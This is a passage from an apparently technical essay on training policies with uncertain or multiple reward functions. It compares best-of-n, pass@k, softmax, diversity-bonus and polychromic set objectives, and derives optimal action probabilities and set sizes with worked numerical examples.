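Even a good reward distribution has no effect if the rewards are averaged before the set function is applied. In the running example, averaging gives one reward function worth 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With n draws and probability p of taking A, the best-of-n objective becomes

0.75 − 0.5(1 − p)ⁿ,

because the set scores 0.75 unless every draw is B. This is highest at p = 1 for every n, so the policy commits to A however many actions it may draw. Averaging first also lowers the score of the pair {A, B} from 1 to 0.75.

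The mistake is easy to make because most training code takes one number per answer, and a panel's average score is the obvious number to supply. The mistake can also happen before training starts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studied the standard method of fitting one reward model to the votes of people who differ in ways the data do not record. The fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to one of the others. In the population that splits evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, all three answers have a Borda count of one half, so the model scores them equally and does not show that B is nobody's favourite.

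Opposed preferences are the extreme case. Suppose that R₁ pays +1 for A and −1 for B, that R₂ = −R₁, and that both are equally likely. The average reward is zero for every action, so it provides no signal for ordinary training. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a small model rewarded for matching or opposing the parity of a number. Yet the pair {A, B} always contains an action worth +1. If R₁ has probability 0.75 instead, the average reward is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so training makes progress only towards A.

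### Drawing weights for the components of a reward

Vector Policy Optimization draws the random weights for its reward components from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all combinations of non-negative weights that sum to 1 equally likely. With two components, the first weight w is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second is 1 − w. An answer that scores (1, 0) on the components is worth w, and one that scores (0, 1) is worth 1 − w. Each answer is worth 0.5 on average, and the better of the two for each w is worth 0.75 on average.

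Under weights of this kind, some sensible compromises add nothing to the objective. An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other answer is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give the example of a third answer that scores (0.49, 0.49). It is Pareto-optimal because each of the others is worse on one component. But its weighted score is always 0.49, and under every weighting one of the others scores at least 0.5. It is therefore not supported, and adding it does not raise the objective.

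An answer that scores (0.6, 0.6) is supported, because it has the highest reward when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding it to the other two raises the set's average from 0.75 to 0.76.

The omission matters if some users need a minimum on both components. A user who requires at least 0.4 on each would reject (1, 0) and (0, 1) and accept (0.49, 0.49). To cover such users, the designer has to include non-linear reward functions, such as one that gives a reward only when both minimums are met. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their proofs cover only linear weights.

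With a uniform Dirichlet distribution over the weights, a program's score also tends to vary less between draws as the number of components grows. Suppose a programming task has 32 tests, and two programs each pass a different half of them. The total weight on one program's 16 tests is usually close to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The better program in each draw therefore averages only about 0.57, compared with 0.75 when there are two components. If each reward function put all its weight on a single test, the better program would always score 1. Designers who expect sharply different demands can approach this case by lowering the Dirichlet parameters below 1, which concentrates the weight in each draw on a few components.

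Finally, the best answer has to differ between components. If two components are always equal, every weighting gives the same scores, so the same answer is best under all of them. If the components are nearly collinear, rising and falling almost together, adding a second answer helps only slightly. With answers at (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), either one alone averages 0.95, while taking the better of the two under each weighting averages 0.975.

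Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the average correlation between components in the outputs of their trained models. It was 0.95 on the UltraFeedback prompts, where the method brought no gain. But the gain is only loosely related to the correlation. The best of 16 answers improved on ordinary training by 0.027 on a tool-use task with a correlation of 0.86, and by only slightly more, 0.036, on a reasoning task with a correlation of 0.03. This may be because answers that fail on every component raise the correlation without affecting which of the good answers wins. A more direct check is to score a sample of answers under many random weightings of the components and measure how often the winner changes and by how much it wins.

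## Choosing how a set of actions is scored

Given a reward distribution, the set function f determines what the policy can gain from it. The choice of f depends on how people will use the set. The mean fits when they pick an action at random, the maximum when they always pick the best one, and the minimum when any of the actions might be used.

### How much each success adds

When every reward is 0 or 1, most set functions depend only on k, the number of successful actions in the set. The table gives the scores for n = 4. All of these functions give 0 when k = 0.

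| Set function | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote between two answers | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward times pairwise diversity | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The softmax is a weighted average in which an action with reward r has a weight proportional to e^r, so k successes among n draws score ke/(ke + n − k). The diversity score is the sum of the successful actions' rewards, each multiplied by the share of the other draws that differ from that action. If all k successes are the same action, the score is k(n − k)/(n − 1). GX-Chen and colleagues derive both formulas.

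In the running example, the same functions give these expected scores to three possible sets of four actions:

| Set function | Four A | Three A, one B | Two A, two B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Softmax | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Maximum | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Reward times pairwise diversity | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one A with a B in a set of four As adds the value of a first success when B is right and loses the value of a fourth success when A is right. Under the maximum, the first success is worth 1 and the fourth is worth nothing, so the swap raises the expected score however unlikely B is. Under the mean, both are worth 0.25, so the swap helps only if B is more likely than A. The softmax is in between. Its first success is worth 0.48 and its fourth 0.11, so the swap helps if B's probability exceeds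 about 19%.

Scoring a set by its minimum reverses the incentive, because the set succeeds only if every action in it does. If the policy takes A with probability p, four independent draws score 0.75p⁴ + 0.25(1 − p)⁴, which is highest at p = 1. Even when A and B are equally likely to be right, always taking the same action scores 0.5, while an even mixture scores only 0.0625. The same incentive applies to the set-valued policies for doctors, because their sets are also scored by the worst member.

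A majority vote gives no reason to hedge either. It picks the most common answer without any information about which one is right, so always answering A does at least as well. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use majority voting as a training objective in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, for problems with short answers that a program can check. Its purpose there is to make the right answer the most common one, rather than to hedge.

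The softmax objective is also the expected reward when a fallible selector picks each action with a probability proportional to e^r. Given one right and one wrong action, this selector picks the right one 73% of the time. That is below the 75% accuracy at which hedging starts to help in the running example, and with two draws the softmax objective favours always taking A. With four draws, it favours a little hedging. Multiplying the rewards by a constant β before computing the weights changes the selector's accuracy to 1/(1 + e^−β). The score is the mean at β = 0 and approaches the maximum as β grows. A designer who has measured 90% accuracy on such pairs could therefore set β to about 2.2 instead of assuming perfect selection.

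### When the best policy spreads evenly

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that a family of set functions leads to the same diverse policy. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns m equally likely one-hot reward functions, each rewarding a different action. If the score is strictly increasing and strictly concave in the number of successes, so that each extra success adds something but less than the one before, then it is optimal to take each of the m rewarded actions with probability 1/m.

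The proof looks at one reward function at a time. Let pᵢ be the probability that a single draw succeeds under reward function i. The number of successes among n draws then has a binomial distribution, and the slope of the objective with respect to pᵢ is

(n/m) · E[f(S + 1) − f(S)],

where S is the number of successes among the other n − 1 draws and f(k) is the score for k successes. The expectation is the average value of one more success. Raising pᵢ makes S larger on average, and later successes add less, so the slope falls. If one action has a higher probability than another, its slope is therefore lower, and moving probability to the other action improves the objective. The improvement stops only when all the probabilities are equal.

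Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one favoring A and the other B, and a policy that takes A 80% of the time is scored using the softmax with four draws. When A is right, one more A adds 0.15 to the score on average, because the other three draws usually contain several As already. When B is right, one more B adds 0.36. Shifting probability from A to B keeps improving the objective until the policy takes each action half the time.

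The maximum doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because a second success adds nothing, so GX-Chen and colleagues prove this case separately. One more success helps only if the other n − 1 draws all fail, which happens with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This probability also falls as pᵢ rises, so the best probabilities are again equal. The theorem's argument needs only that additional successes never reduce the score, never add more than earlier ones, and do not all add the same amount. The maximum meets these weaker conditions. The mean fails the last one, so every mixture of the rewarded actions gets the same score.

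When the reward functions have unequal probabilities, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the choice of set function affects how much the policy spreads across actions. With four independent draws in the running example, the best policy takes A about 59% of the time under the maximum and about 87% under the softmax.

### The maximum as a distorted expectation

The maximum also has an interpretation from the theory of risk. Fix one reward function and rank the rewards that a single draw from the policy might earn, from worst to best. An ordinary expectation gives every percentile of this ranking the same weight. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the expected best of n draws is

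∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u^(1/n)) du,

where F⁻¹(v) is the reward at percentile v, written as a number between 0 and 1. The formula holds because the largest of n independent uniform random numbers has the same distribution as u^(1/n) for a single uniform u. Without the exponent 1/n, the integral would be the ordinary mean. With n = 4, the midpoint u = 0.5 becomes 0.84, so the median result of a best-of-four set equals the 84th percentile of a single draw.

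For example, if a single draw succeeds 25% of the time, F⁻¹(v) is 1 when v exceeds 0.75 and 0 otherwise. For n = 4, u^(1/4) exceeds 0.75 when u exceeds 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The integral is therefore 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68, which is the chance that at least one of four draws succeeds.

Economists and actuaries call this kind of reweighting a distortion risk measure. Expected utility instead transforms each reward and then averages with the original probabilities. For 0/1 rewards, any expected utility is linear in the success probability p, so no transformation of single rewards can reproduce the best-of-n objective, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is curved.

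The extra weight on good outcomes applies only to the draws from the policy. The average over reward functions uses their original probabilities, so favourable reward functions aren't treated as more likely to be correct.

### Best-of-n and pass@k training with one reward

Much of the work on language models scores a set of answers by the highest reward among them, using a single known reward function. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues for training on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, because users often prompt a model several times and look for an answer that works. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends this objective to graded rewards by using the expected maximum reward over k independent samples. Tang, Zheng and colleagues use a general form that allows any function of the k answers, but still with one reward function.

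With a single reward function, none of these objectives requires a diverse policy. If p is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest at p = 1. A policy that always repeats one correct answer therefore scores as well as one that spreads its attempts over several. Spreading attempts evenly over the correct answers becomes the only optimum when each correct answer has its own equally likely reward function.

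Pass@k training can still keep a policy varied for a while. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* describes a path on which the policy's randomness first increases, then gradually declines until the policy reaches the deterministic optimum. This may be enough for a designer who wants variety only during training, but it gives no reason to expect variety at the end.

The objective also matters when one model has to handle many prompts and can't be perfect on all of them. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that pass@k training reweights the prompts, so an update that improves pass@k can lower pass@1, the success rate of single attempts. For k = 4, the slope of 1 − (1 − p)⁴ is 2.9 at p = 0.1 and only 0.004 at p = 0.9, so training gives hard prompts much more weight. Suppose a change to the model raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 10% to 20%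 and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 70%. The average pass@1 falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while the average pass@4 rises from 0.67 to 0.79. This tradeoff comes from the limits of a shared model and not from uncertainty about the reward, since the right answer to each prompt is known.

### Entropy and diversity bonuses

A different approach keeps one reward function and adds an explicit incentive for variety. For example, an entropy bonus adds β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. The optimal policy then takes each action with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for three actions and β = 0.5, the policy takes each good action 46.8% of the time and the bad one 6.3% of the time.

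This leakage grows with the number of bad actions. With 1,000 actions of reward 0 instead of one, the same policy would take a bad action more than 98% of the time. A smaller β reduces the leakage but magnifies small differences between good actions. At β = 0.1, two actions worth 1 and 0.9 get 73% and 27% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of the bonus, that it needs no information beyond the original reward. Their method needs a reward distribution, and diversity bonuses need a measure of how different two actions are.

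A diversity bonus can multiply the reward or add to it. The multiplying version in the first table gives each action its reward times the share of other draws that differ from it. Suppose A and B are good and C is bad. A policy that splits its draws evenly between A and C earns an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per draw, while one that takes A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time earns 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The policy that is wrong half the time therefore scores higher than the one that is nearly always right. An even mixture of A and B still scores highest, at 0.5. But if A is the only good action, the score is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking A, so the highest-scoring policy takes a bad action half the time.

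An additive bonus is easier to control, but its effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. Suppose each draw's bonus is α times the share of other draws that differ from it. With three actions whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the best policy avoids the zero-reward action as long as α is at most 1. At α = 2, it takes that action about 17% of the time. If the rewards were ten times smaller, the limit on α would be too.

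GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA, their framework of set functions and random rewards, ranks suboptimal policies correctly where diversity bonuses do not. Whether its ranking is correct depends on what the reward functions represent. Suppose that there are two equally likely reward functions, one that rewards only A and one that rewards only B, and that the score is the best of four draws. A policy that always takes A scores 0.5. A policy that takes A and B 25% of the time each, and a useless action the other 50%, scores 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. That ranking makes sense if half the users want A and half want B, since always taking A fails half of them. But if A and B are two valid answers that would each satisfy everyone, the objective ranks a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is always right, the same fault GX-Chen and colleagues find in diversity bonuses.

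A narrower version of the claim holds. Under the best-of-n objective, moving probability from an action that earns no reward under any reward function to one that earns reward under at least one of them never lowers the score. The best policy therefore never needs to take bad actions, whereas under the multiplying bonus it sometimes does.

### Crediting attempts that fail

Researchers who work on polychromic objectives want some wrong attempts to earn credit. Hamid and colleagues worry that a model that loses its variety in training also stops finding new behaviours. Their objectives multiply a set's reward by its diversity, and both terms have the same range. The reward term has to increase with the rewards in the set, and the diversity term has to decrease with repetition. If either term is zero, the set scores zero, however high the other term is.

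Hamid and colleagues analyse the version for single actions with 0/1 rewards, in which diversity is the share of distinct actions and a set of identical actions scores 0. They prove that once a successful action is probable enough, the objective stops pushing the policy to repeat it more often.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that solve reasoning problems. A second language model groups the answers to a problem by strategy, ignoring differences in wording. The score of a set is its average reward times the number of distinct strategies divided by n. Four correct answers with one strategy score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and four correct answers with two strategies score 0.5. Two correct answers that share a strategy, together with two wrong answers that try two others, score 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375, which is more than four correct answers with one strategy.

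They justify this ranking with two aims. The first is optimism under uncertainty, meaning that the model should keep working on a promising strategy before it succeeds. In their example, a programmer tries dynamic programming, an efficient method that reuses solutions to smaller subproblems. If the first attempts fail the tests, the programmer should refine them instead of going straight back to a slow exhaustive search. The second aim is synergy, meaning that training favours answers that help make a set both accurate and varied.

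To compare objectives, Orney and colleagues compute how much an answer changes the average score of a set that contains it. Under pass@n, the change for a wrong answer is (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the chance that one answer is correct. This is never positive, so pass@n never encourages a wrong answer, however original. With an additive bonus of λ times an answer's diversity, a wrong answer gains only if its diversity exceeds the average by at least p/λ. If diversity is at most 1 and λ is 0.5, no wrong answer can gain once p exceeds 0.5. But under the polychromic score, a wrong but novel answer can share the credit for correct answers in the same set, and the incentive to explore doesn't disappear as the model improves.

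That lasting incentive is also the objective's main weakness if it is meant to describe the policy one wants at the end. Suppose one strategy works, every wrong answer uses a new strategy, and n = 4. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the Poly-EPO score averages p(4 − 3p)/4, which is highest when p is 2/3. When the model is right 90% of the time, a new wrong answer raises the average score of its set by about 0.08, while a correct answer lowers it by about 0.01, so training would push the model towards more mistakes. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same general objection, that the best policy under such a score doesn't maximize reward. Even with two good actions and one bad action, the best policy for sets of four takes the bad action about 7% of the time.

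A related score penalizes repetition without measuring diversity separately. Hamid and colleagues consider dividing each answer's reward by the number of times that answer appears in the set, then taking the highest result. A set whose only correct answer appears once scores 1, while a set of four copies of that answer scores 0.25. With two draws and only one correct answer, the best policy gives that answer two thirds of the time, so this score also favors a policy that is sometimes wrong.

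*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a diversity measure. Its model writes several independent lines of reasoning, called traces, then reads them and writes a final answer. The set function is the expected reward of that answer, so a set of traces is valuable if it helps the model answer correctly, even if no trace is correct by itself. Suppose one trace solves the first half of a problem and another solves the second half. Each may earn a reward of 0 alone, in which case their mean and maximum are also 0. But a final answer that combines them could be correct, and both traces would then earn credit for it.

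This differs from pass@k and majority voting, which Hamid and colleagues describe as filters because they return one of the answers already drawn. It also differs from set functions that use only the rewards, because the result depends on what the traces contain and can depend on their order. Variety among traces helps here only to the extent that the final step can use it. In the running example, traces that support A and B don't show which meaning the user intended, so the single final answer can be right at most 75% of the time.

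Polychromic objectives and SPIRAL therefore address a different problem than a reward distribution does. They are useful when failed attempts could lead to better ones, or when a later step can combine attempts. Under the best-of-n objective, a strategy earns credit only if some reward function in the distribution rewards it, so this objective can't encourage a strategy merely because it is new.

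### Combining several rewards into one objective

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also works with several reward functions, R₁ to R_d, and usually combines them in one of two ways. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies a function s to each action's rewards, then averages the results over the policy's actions: E[s(R₁(Y), …, R_d(Y))]. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages each reward over the policy's actions, then applies s to the averages: s(E[R₁(Y)], …, E[R_d(Y)]).

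The ESR is an ordinary expected reward, with s(R₁, …, R_d) as the reward function, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with one-hot rewards. If s treats the reward functions alike, every rewarded action has the same value, whichever function rewards it. The ESR then depends only on how often the policy takes a rewarded action, so always taking A scores as well as an even mixture of A and B.

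The SER can be higher for a mixture of actions than for a single action. If s is the sum of the square roots of the expected rewards, always taking A gives 1 and an even mixture of A and B gives 2 × √0.5, about 1.41. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the SER can have diverse optimal policies, but object that it uses only the mean of each reward's distribution and is hard to estimate without bias from a sample of actions.

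The objection about averages doesn't apply when the rewards are 0 or 1. The average reward under reward function i is then the success probability pᵢ, which determines the whole distribution. If reward function i has probability αᵢ, the best-of-n objective is

Σ αᵢ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ).

This formula, which appears in the proofs by GX-Chen and colleagues, is a concave function of the expected rewards p₁ to p_m, so it is an SER objective. For two draws in the running example, it gives 0.75(1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25(1 − p²), the same J(p) that the best-of-two objective gave at the start. With binary rewards, the only remaining difference from the SER is therefore whether an unbiased estimator is available.

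That difference is still useful, because the maximum of n draws is an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which makes the objective straightforward to train on. The same isn't true of √p. If p is 0.25, √p is 0.5, but the square root of the success rate in a sample of four draws is 0.40 on average, because the square root of an average is not the average of the square roots. The advantage isn't unique to the maximum. A fixed number n of 0/1 draws can give an unbiased estimate of any polynomial in p of degree n or less, and two independent draws are enough to estimate the product of two success probabilities, which is another SER objective.

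GX-Chen and colleagues add that their method can sample a few reward functions at a time, while multi-objective methods typically evaluate all of them. Sampling works because their objective is an average over reward functions. It would also work for any other SER objective of that form, but not for a product across reward functions.

The objection about averages applies again when rewards are graded. Suppose that, under a single reward function, one policy always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so every SER objective gives them the same score. But the best of two draws averages 0.5 for the steady policy and 0.75 for the variable one, so a selector who can choose between two drafts would do better with the variable policy.

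## Calculating the best policy and the set size before training

Once a designer has chosen a reward distribution, a set function and a set size, they can often calculate the best policy before training. That policy shows how often a well-trained model should give each answer, so the designer can later check the model against it. For one-hot rewards and the best-of-n objective, the calculation takes a few lines.

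### The formula for one-hot rewards

Suppose that reward function i has probability αᵢ and rewards only action i, which the policy takes with probability pᵢ. The objective is Σ αᵢ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ), and its slope with respect to pᵢ is n times

αᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the marginal improvement from one more draw of action i. The draw helps only if i is right and the other n − 1 draws all miss it. At the optimum, every action in use must have the same marginal improvement, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one to another. So 1 − pᵢ has to be proportional to cᵢ = αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)). If k actions are in use, their probabilities sum to 1 and the values 1 − pᵢ sum to k − 1, which gives

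pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1)cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₖ).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula as their Proposition 4.2. If all m reward functions are equally likely, the formula reduces to 1/m for all n ≥ 2, which is their Proposition 3.2.

In the running example with two draws, c is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B, so the best policy picks A with probability 1 − 1.33/5.33 = 0.75. With three draws, c is 1.15 for A and 2 for B, and the probability of picking A is 0.634.

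| Draws | Best probability of A | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.568 | 0.974 |

As n grows, A's share falls towards one half. With many draws, A is almost certain to appear anyway, so an extra draw helps more if it is B.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, but the formula still applies if each reward function accepts a group of answers and the groups don't overlap. Then pᵢ is the total probability of the answers in group i.

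### When an unlikely action gets nothing

With three or more reward functions, the formula can produce a negative number for the least likely action. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore order the actions by αᵢ and take k as large as possible while the last action's probability stays positive. The remaining actions get zero. For reward probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policies are:

| Draws | First action | Second action | Third action |
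|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.509 | 0.382 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.411 | 0.350 | 0.239 |

The marginal improvements explain why the best policy leaves out the third action until there are four draws. With two draws, one more draw of the first or second action adds 0.2 to the score, while a draw of the third can add at most 0.1, its chance of being right. With three draws, the improvement from either of the first two actions falls to 0.103, which is still slightly more than the third can add. With four, it would fall to 0.052 if the policy used only the first two actions, so the best policy also uses the third.

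The best policy always gives the second most likely action some probability, because committing to the most likely action is never optimal when another could beat it. The policy may include less likely actions only when there are many draws. With reward probabilities of 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, it includes the third action only once n reaches 7.

If a designer adds a reward function to protect a small group of users and n is small, the new function may not change the best policy, leaving those users with nothing that suits them. The designer would then have to raise n, give the function more weight than the group's share, or use a coordinated set.

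### Copying the reward probabilities

The best policy matches the reward probabilities when there are two one-hot reward functions and two draws, as with the 0.75 for A at n = 2, and when any number of one-hot reward functions are equally likely. Otherwise, it matches them only by numerical coincidence. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and two draws, the best policy takes the three actions 61%, 35% and 3% of the time, which is much more concentrated than the reward distribution. With many draws, it is more even than the reward distribution.

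GX-Chen and colleagues report that one policy they trained in a test with graded rewards covers each reward function's best action in proportion to that function's weight. Based on their formula for one-hot rewards, we shouldn't expect exact proportions in general.

A designer who wants a particular mix of answers can solve the formula for the weights. The policy will take each action with probability pᵢ if the reward functions have weights proportional to 1/(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. A 75/25 mix with four draws, for example, requires weights of about 0.964 and 0.036. Choosing the weights this way is reasonable when several answers are valid and the designer is free to choose the mix. It makes no sense when the weights stand for beliefs or for shares of users, because the policy would then be optimal for the wrong distribution.

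### The condition for any rewards

Most rewards are graded rather than one-hot, and Tong and colleagues give an optimality condition that covers both kinds. Let W be the highest reward among the other n − 1 draws. The marginal improvement of action a is E[max(R_a − W, 0)], where the expectation is over the reward functions and those draws. In an optimal policy, every action the policy takes with positive probability has the same marginal improvement, and no other action has a larger one. Because the objective is concave, any policy that meets this condition is optimal.

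With two draws, W is the reward of a single draw, so the condition becomes a set of linear equations. Take the earlier case in which a compromise action C is worth 0.8 whichever reward function is right. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The marginal improvements are:

- for A, 0.75(b + 0.2c), because A beats B by 1 and C by 0.2 when A is right
- for B, 0.25(a + 0.2c), by the same reasoning
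- for C, 0.6b + 0.2a, because C beats the wrong action by 0.8.

Setting the three equal gives the probabilities reported earlier, about 43%, 8% and 49%, and a common marginal improvement of 0.132.

For larger sets the equations are no longer linear, but a computer can climb to the optimum, and concavity means that it can't get stuck on a lower peak. Nishimori and colleagues provide an exact formula for the score under one reward function, which avoids having to simulate the draws. Suppose that three actions are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With two draws, the expected best reward is

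0.9 − 0.3 × 0.5² − 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.805.

The score starts at 0.9, the reward of the best action. It drops by 0.3 if both draws miss that action, and by another 0.5 if both also miss the second best. Sorting the actions by reward takes most of the computation, so calculating the score takes no longer for a hundred draws than for two. To find the best policy, a program samples reward functions, averages the policy's scores under them, and adjusts the action probabilities to raise the average. The method needs the reward of every action, so it can't be used over all the answers a language model could give.

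### How often an action is best, and by how much

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, also randomises in response to uncertainty. It draws one reward function from the distribution and takes the action that is best under it, so it takes each action with the probability that the action is best. In the running example, it takes A three times in four, the same as the best policy for two draws.

The two rules give different results once the rewards differ in size. Tong and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling uses only the probability that an action is best, while the best-of-n objective also counts the size of the possible improvement. The earlier example from Nishimori and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. A safe arm always gives 2, and a risky arm gives x with probability 1/x and nothing otherwise.

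| Payout x of the risky arm | Thompson sampling takes it | Best policy for two draws takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 48% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |

At x = 2.1, the risky arm often wins, but only by 0.1. At x = 10, it rarely wins, but when it does, it wins by 8. As x rises, Thompson sampling takes the risky arm less often because the arm is less likely to win, while the best-of-two policy takes it more often.

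With normally distributed beliefs, how often each rule picks the arm with the lower estimate depends on the gap between the two estimates and on the standard deviation of the difference between the arms' true values. Suppose the gap is 1. If the standard deviation is also 1, Thompson sampling picks the arm with the lower estimate 16% of the time, and the best policy for two draws picks it 7% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, they pick it 31% and 22% of the time. Both rules explore more when uncertainty is greater, but the best policy for two draws gives less weight to the many cases in which the arm with the lower estimate would win narrowly.

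Psychologists have a related term, probability matching, for choosing options in proportion to how often they pay off. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) cites reports of it in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. It also cites a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the option that paid off more often, which is the better strategy if only one choice counts each time.

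### Trying until something works

The best-of-n objective allows a fixed number of attempts. Sometimes there is no limit, and the aim is to succeed as soon as possible. Eysenbach and Levine use the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. If the cookie is in the right-hand jar, a policy that always looks in the left-hand jar never finds it.

If action i is right, a policy that takes it with probability pᵢ on every attempt needs 1/pᵢ attempts on average. The expected number of tries is therefore

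Σ αᵢ/pᵢ.

To minimise it, we again equalise slopes. Here the slope for action i has size αᵢ/pᵢ², so pᵢ must be proportional to the square root of αᵢ, and the lowest possible value is (Σ √αᵢ)². In the running example, √0.75 = 0.866 and √0.25 = 0.5. The best policy takes A with probability 0.866/1.366 = 0.634 and needs 1.87 tries on average. This agrees with the solution of Eysenbach and Levine. (They describe the quantity as regret, counting 1 for every failed attempt and 0 for the successful one. Their formula also counts the successful attempt, but subtracting 1 would not change the best policy.)

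Copying the reward probabilities is worse. Each term αᵢ/pᵢ is then 1, so the average is 2 tries, the same as for an even mixture. Always choosing A has no finite average, because the search never ends when B is right.

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied the same problem in security screening, assuming that officials know exactly how likely each person is to be an offender. According to the abstract, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010), screening people in proportion to that probability is no more efficient than screening at random, because officials waste effort repeatedly checking the same innocent people with high probabilities. Press also finds that square-root sampling is optimal.

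For two one-hot reward functions, the square-root policy is the same as the best policy for three draws. With more reward functions, the two can differ, because a search with no limit on draws has to include every action. For example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the square-root policy takes the third action 19% of the time, while the best policy for three draws never takes it.

All of this assumes that the searcher forgets what has failed. A searcher with a memory would try A and then B, which takes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 tries on average and involves no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their model with a doctor who prescribes one drug after another until the patient recovers. But a doctor keeps notes and would not normally repeat a drug that had just failed, so this is a poor example of a memoryless policy. A group of searchers who work separately and don't share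 their results would be a better one.

The square root appears because the penalty is the average number of tries. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020), in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, prove a result in information theory that covers other penalties. If the penalty is the expected ρ-th power of the number of tries, the best policy takes action i in proportion to αᵢ^(1/(1+ρ)). The result also holds for powers between −1 and 0, where a higher average is better.

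| Averaged over reward functions | Action i in proportion to | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one try | (commits to the likeliest) | 1 |
| Square root of that chance | αᵢ² | 0.9 |
| Logarithm of the expected tries | αᵢ | 0.75 |
| Expected tries | √αᵢ | 0.634 |
| Square of the expected tries | cube root of αᵢ | 0.591 |

Exact matching is thus the best policy when we score each search by the logarithm of its expected number of tries, so going from 2 tries to 4 is as bad as going from 50 to 100. The more heavily we penalize long searches, the more even the best policy becomes.

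Eysenbach and Levine use the square-root result to explain why an entropy bonus often works well. With a bonus of strength 1, the optimal probabilities are proportional to e^r, so a reward of r = ½ log αᵢ produces the square-root policy. An action that can't be right has αᵢ = 0 and therefore a reward of minus infinity, so the bonus no longer gives it any probability. In a simulation with five arms and ten randomly generated sets of beliefs, the method converged to the policy with the fewest expected tries.

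However, a designer who can write down ½ log αᵢ already knows the reward distribution and can calculate the policy directly. For tasks with several steps, Eysenbach and Levine prove that a suitable reward exists if some policy can produce the square-root distribution, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how to find it. They also suggest that evolution may have favoured matching because it copes with uncertainty. But in the running example, their optimum for a search without memory would be 63%, while exact matching gives 75%, which is optimal for two draws or for the logarithmic penalty.

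### Choosing the set size

If a selector will see a known number of draws, the designer should normally optimise for that number. When the reward functions are not equally likely, the best policy depends on n, and a mismatch lowers the score. In the running example:

| Policy | Score with 1 draw | With 2 draws | With 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 1 draw (always A) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best for 2 draws (A at 0.75) | 0.625 | 0.8125 | 0.940 |
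| Best for 5 draws (A at 0.568) | 0.534 | 0.779 | 0.974 |

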